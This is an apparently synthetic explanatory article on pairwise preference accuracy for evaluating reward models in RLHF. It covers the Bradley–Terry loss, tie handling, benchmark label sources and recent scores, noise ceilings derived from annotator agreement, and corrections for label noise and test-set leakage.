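# Pairwise preference accuracy as a measure of reward models: its noise ceiling and its validity

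## What is pairwise preference accuracy, and how is it computed?

Pairwise preference accuracy is the usual measure of how good a reward model is. A reward model is a program, nearly always an adapted language model, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, ideally a higher one for answers people like better. After a language model has learned to predict text, chatbot developers use these scores to train it to give answers people prefer. To compute the accuracy, they take pairs of answers for which they already know the preferred one, and calculate the fraction of pairs in which the reward model gives that answer the higher score.

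### From comparisons to scores

Pairwise preference accuracy is computed from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label that marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. The label doesn't record why that answer was chosen or whether the choice was easy.

To get from comparisons to scores, developers need an assumption that links the two. Almost all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Under it, the probability that someone prefers the first answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

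P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The difference r₁ − r₂ is the margin, and σ is the logistic function. A margin of 0 gives a 50% probability that the first answer is preferred, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 2 gives 88%. Training makes the observed labels as probable as possible by minimising the average of −ln σ(r⁺ − r⁻) over the training pairs, where r⁺ is the score of the chosen answer and r⁻ the score of the rejected one. A pair has a loss of 0.13 if its margin r⁺ − r⁻ is +2, 0.69 if the margin is 0, and 2.13 if the margin is −2, meaning the model scores the rejected answer higher by 2.

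The most common reward model design adds one layer of weights to an existing language model to convert its internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single number. Some other designs compute the reward from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the answer, and "generative" reward models write a critique before giving a score or naming a winner.

The scores have two main uses. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score, with no further training. The other use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which changes the language model itself. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, set out the standard pipeline. Developers first train a reward model, or download a public one, on the assumption that the preference data reflect some unknown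 ground-truth reward. An algorithm such as PPO or GRPO then samples answers from the language model (the policy), scores them, and adjusts the policy to raise

average reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The second term measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have drifted from their starting values, and λ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Training aims to raise the reward model's score in the hope that the ground-truth reward rises with it.

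### The formula

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give a definition that covers equal scores as well. For N preference pairs,

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ [ 1(r⁺ > r⁻) + ½ × 1(r⁺ = r⁻) ]

where 1(·) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Here are five invented pairs, each from a different prompt:

| Pair | Chosen answer's score | Rejected answer's score | Margin | Credit |
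|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.4 | +1.7 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −1.5 | +1.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | ½ |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | −2.0 | +5.2 | 1 |

The credits add up to 3.5, so the accuracy is 3.5/5 = 70%. Pair 3 gets half credit because that is what a coin flip would earn on average. If ties earned no credit, a reward model that gave every answer the same score would get 0%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The rule matters for judges that mark out of ten, because they often produce exact ties. Models that output a continuous number rarely do.

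Statisticians will recognise the quantity. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how well two rankings agree, is the number of pairs ordered the same way minus the number ordered the opposite way, divided by the number of pairs. If no scores are equal and the accuracy is a, then a share a of the pairs agree and 1 − a disagree, so tau = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1. Drop pair 3 from the example and three of the remaining four pairs are right: accuracy 75%, tau 0.5. An accuracy of 50% corresponds to a tau of 0, and 100% to a tau of 1. (Tau normally covers every pair that one ranked list can form, whereas here it covers only the pairs in the dataset.)

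Accuracy does not depend on the size of the margin. Pair 5, which the model gets right by a wide margin, counts the same as pair 2, and pair 4 would still count as zero if the rejected answer had scored 50. Applying a strictly increasing function to all the scores for a prompt also leaves accuracy unchanged, even if the function differs from prompt to prompt. For example, dividing every score in the table by 1,000 keeps the accuracy at 70%, but it lowers the Bradley–Terry probability for pair 5 from 99.5% to 50.1% and raises the average training loss from 0.37 to 0.69, about the loss of a model that gives every pair a probability of 50%. Adding 100 to both scores in pair 1 doesn't change the accuracy either, so accuracy contains no information about how the scores for one prompt compare with the scores for another.

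Best-of-n sampling has the same invariance, since the top answer stays on top, but RLHF does not. If the scores are a thousand times smaller and λ is unchanged, the drift penalty outweighs the reward and the policy hardly moves. Practitioners commonly normalise rewards before training, which corrects for a uniform change of scale but not for transformations that stretch some gaps between scores and shrink others.

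### Labels or ground truth

The definition above compares the reward model with the chosen and rejected labels in a dataset. Razin, Wang and colleagues instead use "accuracy" to mean the share of answer pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the ground-truth reward does. Results about one kind of accuracy don't necessarily apply to the other.

Observed labels are available but noisy, because they come from particular people on a particular day (or from particular checking procedures), and people disagree. A reward model that orders every pair as the ground-truth reward does would still fail to match some labels. The ground-truth reward has no such noise, but nobody can observe it for real human preferences, so experimenters usually treat the scores of a stand-in, often a larger reward model, as the truth. Accuracy against a stand-in can reach 100%, which makes it convenient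 for theory and controlled experiments.

The two definitions also treat equal scores differently. The ground-truth version counts a pair as correct if the reward model and the ground-truth reward favour the same answer, or if both rate the answers equal. A reward model that gives equal scores to two answers with different ground-truth rewards therefore gets no credit under this version, but half credit under the label-based formula.

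Pairwise preference accuracy depends on both the reward model and the set of pairs used to test it. Razin, Wang and colleagues point out that benchmark answers mostly come from other language models, whereas during RLHF the reward model scores only answers from the policy being trained. Benchmark accuracy may be misleading if the two kinds of answer differ a lot, so the paper's definition of accuracy allows any distribution of pairs.

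### Chance and sampling error

With two answers, random scoring gets 50%. Some benchmarks instead offer one correct answer among four and count a success only if the correct one gets the highest score, so random scoring succeeds 25% of the time. This is higher than the 12.5% expected from three independent comparisons because all three involve the correct answer's score, and if that score is high, the correct answer tends to win all of them.

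This makes raw percentages hard to compare across formats. A reward model that scores 70% on pairs is 40% of the way from chance to a perfect score, while one that scores 60% on the four-answer format is 47% of the way. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogues, reports both kinds of figure for the same models. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public reward model, prefers the better answer in 83.7% of pairs but ranks the winner above every loser in only 60.9% of cases.

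Measured accuracy also has sampling error, because a benchmark contains a finite number of pairs. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of an accuracy a on N pairs is √(a(1 − a)/N). At 70% on 2,000 pairs, that is √(0.7 × 0.3/2000) = 0.0102, or about one percentage point, so the 95% interval is roughly 68% to 72%. Halving the error takes four times as many pairs. Comparing two reward models on the same pairs is somewhat more precise than using separate samples, because only the pairs that exactly one model gets right affect the difference in accuracy. If those make up 20% of the 2,000, the standard error of the difference is about 1 point, against about 1.4 with a separate sample of that size for each model. A lead of half a point on a benchmark of this size is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better. Pairs that share a prompt are not independent, so the error is larger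 than the formula gives when a benchmark includes them.

### Where the benchmarks get their labels

Five benchmarks recur throughout the literature. Despite the word "preference", most of their labels are not votes.

*RewardBench* (2024), a paper from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), introduced the benchmark of the same name as the first for reward models. According to the abstract, some of its pairs were specially built so that the reason for the label is subtle but verifiable, such as a bug in code or a wrong fact. The benchmark has four sections (Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning), and the overall score is the unweighted mean of the four section scores.

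Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built the successor from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Most of it follows the one-in-four format. The labels come from a different source in each domain:

- In Factuality, two language models judge each answer separately, and the label stands only if they agree.
- Precise Instruction Following uses small programs that check a constraint, for instance that the answer avoids a certain letter.
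- Math relies on majority voting over extracted answers, followed by a manual check of every item.
- In Safety, a language model applies rubrics for when to comply and when to refuse, and people then verify all the examples.
- Focus needs no judge, because the rejected answers respond to a slightly altered prompt and so miss the point of the original.
- Ties has questions with many right answers ("Name a color of the rainbow"). Its score combines two checks: whether all right answers beat all wrong ones, and whether the gap between right and wrong exceeds the spread among the right ones.

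Ties is therefore the only domain in RewardBench 2 where the size of the scores counts. The overall score is an unweighted mean of the six domains, so the 102 Ties questions weigh as much as the 495 Focus prompts. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading public model, has a mean of 84.1 but would have 88.7 if every prompt counted equally. The Precise Instruction Following score is based on 160 prompts and has a standard error of nearly four points.

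RM-Bench tests whether a reward model puts substance before style. *FastGuide* (2026) describes the rejected answers as containing a small but decisive error, unsafe guidance or an unnecessary refusal. According to *Open Rubric System* (2026), the chosen and rejected answers each come in three phrasings, which makes nine possible pairings per prompt. The benchmark sorts these pairings into Easy, Normal and Hard, and the overall score is the mean of the three levels. In Hard pairings, the rejected answer has the more attractive style. Scores below 50% on Hard are common. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), for example, a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B scores 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model must be choosing style over substance in many of the Hard pairings.

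JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with a plausible wrong one from the same language model, and the label is objective correctness. The pairs cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and the overall score is again the plain mean of the four categories. The benchmark is small, and published coding scores are all multiples of 1/42, which suggests that it has 42 coding pairs. If so, each coding pair moves the overall score by 0.6 of a percentage point.

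Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has two parts, which papers report separately. The correctness part draws on five existing tests with checkable answers, including MATH and the coding test MBPP+. Among the five benchmarks discussed here, only PPE's preference part has labels that record which answer real people preferred.

### Recent scores

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained eight conventional reward models on 26 million curated preference pairs, and the best of them still lead in much of this table. The newer entries work differently. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a general language model to score answers against a checklist written for each prompt, and code to verify hard constraints. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) samples scores from a distribution for each answer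 and averages them. The model in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers criterion by criterion before choosing the better one.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PPE preference | PPE correctness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 83.4 | Liu and colleagues |
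| The same, with more training pairs ("40M") | 97.8 | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 | 79.8 | 87.2 | Liu and colleagues |
| Hybrid reward, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | – | 85.1 | 91.1 | – | – | – | Weng and colleagues |
| DRM-Multi-8B | – | 65.6 | 68.8 | 58.6 | 62.5 | 63.8 | Wang and colleagues |
| STEP-GRM-Qwen3-8B | 87.2 | – | 75.7 | – | – | – | Chen, Zhao and colleagues |

The scores listed here are not necessarily the highest reported. On JudgeBench, for example, Liu and colleagues themselves report 86.2 for o3-mini (high), an OpenAI reasoning model. The newest methods don't always score highest either. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a conventional Skywork model averages 90.3 over three benchmarks, while the rubric method that the paper introduces averages 87.2. STEP-GRM has the best average in its own paper's comparison, but that comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2.

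Some of the differences come from the test procedure. A generative judge may see both answers side by side, while a conventional reward model scores each one alone, and *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) warns that RM-Bench scores from the two procedures are not directly comparable. Judges can also favour whichever answer comes first. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal questions, therefore runs each pair in both orders and averages the results. *Open Rubric System* declares a winner only if both orders agree and otherwise records a tie, so the final score depends on how much credit a tie receives.

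Published accuracies for the same public model can differ by several points. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a conventional reward model, gets 59.7 on JudgeBench in Liu and colleagues' table and 53.2 in Wang and colleagues'. A model of this kind gives the same input the same score each time, so sampling noise can't explain the gap if both teams used the same pairs. More likely, the teams used different subsets or different formatting.

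### Why accuracy became the standard

Researchers use pairwise preference accuracy mostly because it takes little compute and no new annotation. Measuring it on two thousand labelled pairs means scoring four thousand responses, whereas testing a reward model directly means running RLHF with it and then evaluating the resulting language model. Accuracy is therefore quick enough to use during development. Liu and colleagues, for example, picked the best version of their reward model at each round by its accuracy on human-verified pairs. Accuracy also depends only on which response the model prefers, so the same measure works for models whose scores run from 0 to 1 or from −30 to 30, and for judges that only name a winner.

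Accuracy also has a theoretical justification. Razin, Wang and colleagues argue that if the labels reflect the ground-truth reward, accuracy indicates how likely it is that raising the reward model's score will also raise the ground-truth reward. In January 2026, *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* described accuracy on fixed sets of pairs as the established paradigm, but noted doubts about whether it tracks the quality of the trained language model. *LegalRewardBench* still uses it as its primary metric. A high score on one set of pairs doesn't guarantee a high score on another. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores climbed from about 80 to above 90, scores on newer benchmarks could rise, fall or stay the same.

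## How high can accuracy go when annotators disagree?

Because people disagree, even an ideal reward model can't match every vote in a benchmark. The noise ceiling is the highest expected accuracy that any predictor can reach on these labels. Its lowest possible value is the rate at which two annotators agree with each other, and it can be up to 12.5 percentage points higher. Researchers often treat the agreement rate as the ceiling itself.

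### Deriving the ceiling

Take one preference pair, and suppose that a share p of the annotator population would choose the first answer. This share is the preference split. If the label comes from one annotator drawn at random, a predictor that names the first answer is right with probability p, and one that names the second is right with probability 1 − p. Tossing a coin, or giving both answers the same score for half credit, earns 50%, which never beats the larger of p and 1 − p. The best predictor therefore always names the majority's answer, and its expected accuracy over a dataset is

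C = E[max(p, 1 − p)]

where E is the average over pairs. Statisticians call the remainder, 1 − C = E[min(p, 1 − p)], the Bayes error.

The agreement rate is the probability that two independently drawn annotators give the same label. Both choose the first answer with probability p² and both choose the second with probability (1 − p)², so

A = E[p² + (1 − p)²]

To compare the two quantities, let d = |2p − 1|, the majority's lead over the minority. It is 0 for an evenly split pair, 0.5 for a 75/25 split and 1 for a unanimous pair. Some algebra gives max(p, 1 − p) = (1 + d)/2 and p² + (1 − p)² = (1 + d²)/2, and therefore

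C = (1 + E[d]) / 2 and A = (1 + E[d²]) / 2

Since d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, so A ≤ C. The average of d also can't exceed the square root of the average of d², which is √(2A − 1). Together these give

A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The ceiling equals the agreement rate only if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split (d = d²). It reaches the upper end of its range only if all pairs are equally contested (d is the same for every pair). At an agreement rate of 70%, for example, the ceiling is 70% if 40% of the pairs are unanimous and 60% are evenly split, but 81.6% if every pair splits about 82 to 18. The ceiling can be as high as 72.4% when the agreement rate is 60%, and 88.7% when it is 80%. For a single pair, the gap between the ceiling and the agreement rate is (d − d²)/2, which is largest for a 75/25 split, at 12.5 points.

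Papers often report Cohen's kappa (κ) instead of raw agreement (A). Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance and rescales the rest so that perfect agreement gives 1. If the dataset shows the two answers in random order, chance agreement is one half, so κ = (A − ½)/½ = 2A − 1. Rescaling the ceiling C the same way gives 2C − 1, the highest expected Kendall's tau a reward model can reach against one person's labels. By the inequality, this lies between κ and √κ. Even when annotators have a kappa of only 0.25, the ceiling can be as high as a tau of 0.5, or 75% accuracy.

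### A worked example

Suppose people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and a dataset has equal numbers of answer pairs with reward differences of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3.

| Reward difference | Share preferring the better answer | Chance that two annotators agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 53.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 60.7% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 79.0% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 91.0% |
| Average | 79.7% | 70.9% |

The noise ceiling is 79.7%, the average of the middle column. Two annotators agree on 70.9% of pairs, but that rate alone would only show that the ceiling is between 70.9% and 82.3%.

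Suppose a reward model orders the three easier kinds of pair correctly but reverses every pair with a difference of 0.5. On those pairs it matches only the 37.8% of annotators who hold the minority view. Its accuracy is still (37.8 + 73.1 + 88.1 + 95.3)/4 = 73.5%, above the 70.9% agreement rate, although it contradicts the majority on a quarter of the dataset. Someone who treated the agreement rate as the ceiling would wrongly conclude that the model had no room to improve.

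The model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, because its choices don't have to vary as theirs do. If annotators split 75/25 on a pair, a model that always picks the majority answer disagrees with a random annotator 25% of the time. Two random annotators disagree when exactly one of them picks the minority answer, which happens 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time. A model that picked each answer as often as annotators do would agree with them no more often than they agree with each other.

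### Agreement as a supposed limit

The belief that annotator agreement limits accuracy is old and widespread. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), which compared human and automatic labels for tweets in 13 languages, took as its main hypothesis that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, list many papers, university lectures and textbook slides that repeat the claim. They also cite an earlier review that found 20 systems, in six papers, that scored above the agreement rate.

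Their own evidence comes from simulations. In the simplest, two artificial annotators label each item "1" with probability σ(x), where x is drawn from a standard normal distribution. A logistic regression learns from 1,000 of these labels and is tested on 100 new items that both annotators have labelled. Over 100 repetitions, the average F1 score was 0.58 between the two annotators and 0.67 between the model and the annotators (F1 is close to plain accuracy here, since both labels are equally common). The corresponding kappas were 0.16 and about 0.35.

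The formulas above predict these results almost exactly. If p = σ(x) and x is normally distributed, they give an agreement rate of 58.7% and a ceiling of 67.5%, or 0.17 and 0.35 on the kappa scale. The regression was already at the ceiling because it had essentially learned to predict the majority label for every item.

Richie and colleagues then tested less favorable settings, in which they gave the two annotators different thresholds, varied how consistent their choices were, and hid from the model one of the two variables the annotators used. The model still beat human agreement over a broad range of settings. It lost its advantage when the hidden variable mattered enough, because a model without the relevant information can't tell which answer the majority prefers. The myth that agreement limits accuracy probably lasted because for years most models were too weak to reach the agreement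 rate. Agreement also correlates with achievable accuracy (r = 0.48 across the repetitions of the simple simulation).

This mistake can lead researchers to collect new annotations unnecessarily. Richie and colleagues report that SimLex-999, a set of word-similarity ratings, was collected partly because models had reached the annotators' agreement rate on older sets. Models may still have had plenty of room to improve on those sets.

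A comparison with human agreement works as a minimum standard. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) uses a language model to simulate students choosing between tutors' answers, and checks it against two of the paper's authors on 204 comparisons. The language model agrees with them at least as often as they agree with each other. The model in the worked example would also pass this check, even though it misorders a quarter of the pairs.

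Raw accuracy is easier to interpret once the ceiling is known. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), five professional designers judged each pair of AI-generated graphics. A small network trained on their choices reaches a pairwise accuracy of 61.1%, and the paper puts the single-rater ceiling at 74.1%. The network therefore gets 46% of the way from random guessing (50%) to the ceiling. Zhu and colleagues describe it as approaching the ceiling, which seems generous, but 61.1% is a much better result here than it would be on a benchmark with undisputed labels.

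### Majority labels raise the ceiling

Many datasets collect several votes per pair and keep the majority's choice as the label. The ceiling is then the probability that the panel's majority matches the majority of the whole population. If the larger share of the population is p, a panel of three gets it right when all three or exactly two of its members hold the majority view:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

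If each annotator picks the better answer with probability p = 0.75, the majority of a panel of three picks it 84% of the time, and the majority of a panel of five 90% of the time. In the worked example, the ceiling rises from 79.7% with one vote to 86.4% with three and 89.5% with five. Most of the remaining shortfall comes from the closest pairs. When the reward difference is 0.5, even a majority of five picks the better answer only 72% of the time. On an evenly split pair, the panel is equally likely to choose either answer, however many people vote.

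Annotators disagree just as much when each label comes from five votes instead of one, but the label now records what most of the panel preferred rather than what one person did. The same reward model can therefore score 77% against single votes and 85% against five-vote labels.

Mixing the two kinds of label produces impressive comparisons that mean little. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a study of persuasive writing, pairs of people agreed on the more persuasive argument 56.0% of the time, while a language model matched the human majority 72.0% of the time. By the formula above, 56.0% agreement allows at most 67.3% accuracy against one person's label. The 72.0% doesn't break that limit, because the model's target was the less noisy majority vote. (The study also reports a Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, of 0.118, close to the 2A − 1 = 0.12 that the agreement rate implies.)

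A fairer test in the same study removes one person from the pool and compares both that person and the language model with the remaining annotators. In 84.1% of comparisons, the model agreed with the remaining annotators at least as often as the excluded person did. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also argues that people and models should be scored against the same target, and measures the effect of not doing so. On one rating task, the correlation between language-model judges and people rises from 0.418 to 0.519 when the target changes from individual raters to the mean of three raters. That increase would be enough to put the judges above the level of agreement between people, even though the judges' ratings are the same.

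### Estimating the ceiling from a few votes

In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) propose a simple estimate of the Bayes error. When p is known for each item, they average the smaller of p and 1 − p across items. This requires neither a trained classifier nor the items themselves. We can't observe p directly in preference data, so the obvious substitute is the share of annotators who chose the first answer.

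This substitute makes the ceiling look too high when votes are few. With a single vote per pair, the larger share is always 100%, so the estimated ceiling is too. With two votes, the larger share is 100% when they agree and 50% when they don't, which averages to (1 + A)/2. Three votes give the same expected value. In the worked example that value is 85.5%, while the real ceiling is 79.7% and the agreement rate allows at most 82.3%. The estimate (1 + A)/2 exceeds this upper bound whenever people disagree at all. Someone with only two or three votes per pair is better off estimating the agreement rate, which can be done without bias from two votes per pair, and reporting the range of ceilings it allows.

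*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) derives how fast the bias shrinks as the number of votes per pair, m, grows. For a pair with a clear majority, the bias falls in proportion to 1/m. With a 75/25 split, for example, the estimated ceiling is too high by at most 0.375/m, or 0.75 of a percentage point with fifty votes. Near an even split, the bias falls only in proportion to 1/√m, so these pairs, which matter most for the ceiling, also need the most votes.

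Holding some votes back instead makes the estimate too low on average. With five votes per pair, one can use three to guess the majority's answer and the other two to grade that guess, but the three votes sometimes pick the wrong side. In the worked example, this method gives 74.8%, the naive estimate from all five votes is 82.8%, and the true ceiling lies between them.

A reward model's own probabilities estimate its accuracy rather than the ceiling, so they can't reliably replace extra votes. A model is calibrated if, among pairs to which it gives a 70% probability, people choose the favoured answer 70% of the time. The average probability it gives to the favoured answer then equals its accuracy, whatever the ceiling is. A model that gives every pair 50% is perfectly calibrated when the answer order is random, but using its probabilities to estimate the ceiling would give 50%. Ushio and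 colleagues prove more generally that even perfectly calibrated probabilities can give a badly wrong Bayes error. They also show that isotonic calibration, a standard method, recovers the right value given enough data, but only if the original probabilities already rank the items in the correct order.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows how much these choices matter for text labelled for emotion, offensiveness and irony. The irony data is the closest of these to preference data, with a yes-or-no label and about five annotators per text. Its estimated error floor ranges from 13.9% to 26.1%, which puts the accuracy ceiling between 74% and 86%, depending on the statistical method and on how much of the disagreement is put down to careless labelling. On GoEmotions, a dataset with 3.4 annotators per text, estimates of the share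 of one classifier's errors due to human disagreement range from 38% to 103%, so it is unclear whether the classifier has plenty of room for improvement or none. Inoshita makes only the conservative claim that at least about 33% of the errors are unavoidable. The same caution seems right for preference benchmarks, which rarely have more votes per pair.

### Correcting for wrong labels

Another way to model noise is to assume that each pair has a true label that is flipped at random with probability e. A reward model with true accuracy t then matches the recorded label when it is right and the label is intact, or when it is wrong and the label is flipped.

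observed = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e = e + t(1 − 2e)

Solving for t gives

true accuracy = (observed − e) / (1 − 2e)

If a fraction e = 10% of labels are flipped uniformly at random, an observed accuracy of 75% corrects to 0.65/0.8 = 81%. The highest expected score is 1 − e = 90%. Uniform flipping means that all pairs are equally contested, so it corresponds to the upper end of the bound on the ceiling. The correction also multiplies sampling error by 1/(1 − 2e), here 1.25.

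The formula holds only if label flips are unrelated to the model's mistakes, and with preferences they usually aren't. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, so the label error rate varies from item to item. Reward models are also most likely to err on those prompts.

In the worked example, if the majority's answer counts as the true label and every minority vote as a flip, the flip rate is 37.8% on the closest pairs, 4.7% on the clearest, and 20.3% on average. The reward model that reverses all the closest pairs has a true accuracy of 75% and an observed accuracy of 73.5%. The correction gives (0.735 − 0.203)/(1 − 0.407) = 90%, which is 15 points too high, while the observed accuracy is only 1.5 points too low.

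The size of the error follows from the covariance, across pairs, between the model being right and the label being flipped. If Cov is that covariance, the corrected value equals

true accuracy − 2 × Cov / (1 − 2e)

where e is now the average flip rate. When flips cluster on the pairs that the model gets wrong, Cov is negative and the correction overshoots. In the extreme case, people split evenly on the hard pairs, and every model scores 50% there no matter how it orders them. The labels then contain no information about the model's ability on hard pairs, and no formula can restore it.

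The rate of random label flips, e, is hard to estimate. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for suspicious labels, over several public datasets, and it flagged 47.8% of the samples in SHP, a large collection of human preferences. That share is not a usable value of e, because a flagged label may simply be a minority opinion or a close call. If e were 47.8%, no reward model could be expected to score above 52.2% on SHP, and the correction would turn an observed accuracy of 55% into one above 100%.

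### Scores above the ceiling

The bound on the ceiling also gives a minimum for annotator agreement. A model can have an expected accuracy of a against single votes only if annotators agree at least (1 + (2a − 1)²)/2 of the time. For example, the best model from Liu and colleagues scores 79.8% on PPE's preference part, so two voters would have to agree on at least 67.8% of those pairs. If they agree less often, something else must explain the score.

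A model may score above the ceiling by chance. On 2,000 pairs with a ceiling of 79.7%, the standard error is about 0.9 points, so a perfect model will sometimes score above 81%. With 400 pairs, the standard error is two points. The top score on a leaderboard is especially likely to be inflated, because ranking by score favors models whose choices happened to match the noisy labels.

Leaked test data is the more worrying explanation. A reward model trained on the test pairs can memorise individual votes, including minority votes that no general rule would predict. Ishida et al. and Ushio et al. both recommend using the Bayes error to check for this, since a score above the ceiling it implies suggests that the model has memorised the test set. The check only detects severe cases, because a weak model can gain ten points from leakage and still score below the ceiling.

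Filtering can have a similar effect without any wrongdoing. Suppose the makers of a benchmark collect two votes per pair and discard the pairs where the votes differ. In the worked example, this would remove 29% of the data and raise the ceiling from 79.7% to 91.8%. A model's score on the filtered pairs could then seem to exceed the ceiling by a wide margin if it were compared with the original annotators' agreement rate. Dropping the pairs that people call ties probably also raises the ceiling, since those tend to be the closest.

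An estimate of the ceiling may be wrong because it comes from the wrong people or conditions. Ushio and colleagues give an example from image recognition. CIFAR-10H, a set of human labels for small photographs, implies a Bayes error larger than the actual error of a Vision Transformer, a standard image classifier. Its annotators saw only shrunken pictures, while the original labels were effectively assigned before the pictures were shrunk, so the annotators' uncertainty overstated the uncertainty in the original labels. A preference ceiling estimated from hurried crowdworkers would likewise be too low for labels from careful experts. Inoshita treats any score above the ceiling as a warning of leakage, mismatched labels or a bad estimate, not as evidence that the classifier is superhuman.

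The remaining, legitimate explanation is that the model may have information about who labelled the pair. The ceiling C assumes that the annotator is a random member of the population. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley–Terry probability from the same assumption. In this derivation, each annotator adds a personal bias to the reward of each answer and picks the higher total, with no randomness in the choice. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across annotators, the share of people who pick the first answer is σ(r₁ − r₂). All the apparent noise comes from not knowing who the annotator is, so a predictor that knew the annotator's biases could reach 100%.

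In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, some annotators labeled the same tweets twice. They sometimes contradicted themselves, though in all but one dataset less often than they contradicted each other. Knowing which annotator gave a label therefore raises the accuracy ceiling, but not to 100%.

If the same few people labelled the training and test pairs, a reward model can learn their shared tastes and score higher, even without being told who labelled each pair. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports a similar case in medicine, where models classify brain recordings as normal or abnormal. Published agreement between specialists is 82–88%, but this did not limit accuracy on TUAB, a dataset labelled by a single team. The paper's explanation is that a model can learn to replicate that team's judgement. For a preference benchmark with a small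 pool of annotators, the ceiling is likewise set by disagreement within the pool, and a reward model that reaches it may predict other people's preferences noticeably less well.

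## How much do annotators disagree in practice, and is their disagreement noise?

In published preference data, two people comparing the same pair of answers typically agree about 55–75% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness or indecision, but a good deal of it seems to reflect real differences in what people want from an answer. Extra votes bring a dataset closer to the truth if carelessness and indecision dominate, but they just hide a minority's preferences if real differences do.

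### Agreement rates and the ceilings they imply

The most quoted figures come from three early RLHF papers. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reports that people agreed with 76% of the labels in a summarisation dataset that Stiennon and colleagues collected at OpenAI. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites the other two figures. Ouyang and colleagues found that the training labellers for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers.

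In three newer datasets, several people labelled each item. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) covers long research reports, Zhu and colleagues had designers compare graphics, and *SocialArena* (2026) tests social intelligence. The table gives the range of ceilings consistent with each agreement rate, with an adjustment for SocialArena.

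| Dataset | Who is compared | Agreement | Ceiling against one label | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation (Stiennon) | People with the recorded labels | 76% | 76–86.1% | – |
| InstructGPT (Ouyang) | Training labellers with each other | 72.6% | 72.6–83.6% | – |
| HH-RLHF (Bai) | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% | at least 63% | – |
| Research reports | Three experts per pair | 71.4% | 71.4–82.7% | 65.7% |
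| Graphic design (Zhu) | Five designers per pair | about 57.5% | 57.5–69.4% | 61.1% (against the majority) |
| SocialArena | Three annotators, four possible labels | 56.7% | 56.7–73.8% | – |

The upper end of each range assumes that both annotators come from the population that labelled the data. This assumption fails for HH-RLHF, where the 63% is agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. The 63% is still a lower limit on the ceiling, because the best predictor of crowdworkers' labels must do at least as well as a researcher. But a reward model could reach 100% if crowdworkers agreed with each other on every pair and differed from the researchers on 37% of them. The 86.1% for summarisation is uncertain for the same reason if the people compared weren't the original labellers.

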